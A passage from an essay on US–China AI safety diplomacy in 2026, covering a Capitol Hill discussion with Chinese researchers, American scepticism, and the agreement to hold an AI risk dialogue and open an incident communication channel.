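American developers cannot decide any of this for China. At the end of April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders invited Tegmark and two Chinese experts to a discussion on Capitol Hill. One of the experts, Yi Zeng, who had signed the 2023 letter, said that scientists still had no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

The other, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, said it was inaccurate to describe the United States and China as being in a race. He wanted them to work together on safety standards because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. This is the reasoning of a stag hunt, in which each side does better by cooperating as long as the other does too. Xue acknowledged that existing efforts, including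 a scientific panel and dialogues at the United Nations, were fragmented and not effective enough. He blamed geopolitical rivalry, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about the risks.

The American reaction showed little trust. Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard", and a Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Neither Zeng nor Xue can commit the Chinese government to anything, so the discussion is better evidence that Chinese experts share the concern than that the government would accept a limit.

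Their governments took a modest step that September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. The two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Amodei welcomed the incident channel but still wanted to keep the export controls on chips.

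President Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Xi's remark doesn't commit China to anything, but it makes it harder to assume that Beijing would reject every limit.

An incident channel can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and regular talks may make each government a little more willing to believe the other. Neither lets the two countries inspect each other's data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not sign their first treaty limiting strategic weapons until 1972. In 2023 Senator Rounds asked for evidence that China would stop if America did. So far, the two governments have agreed only on a forum for discussing the question.
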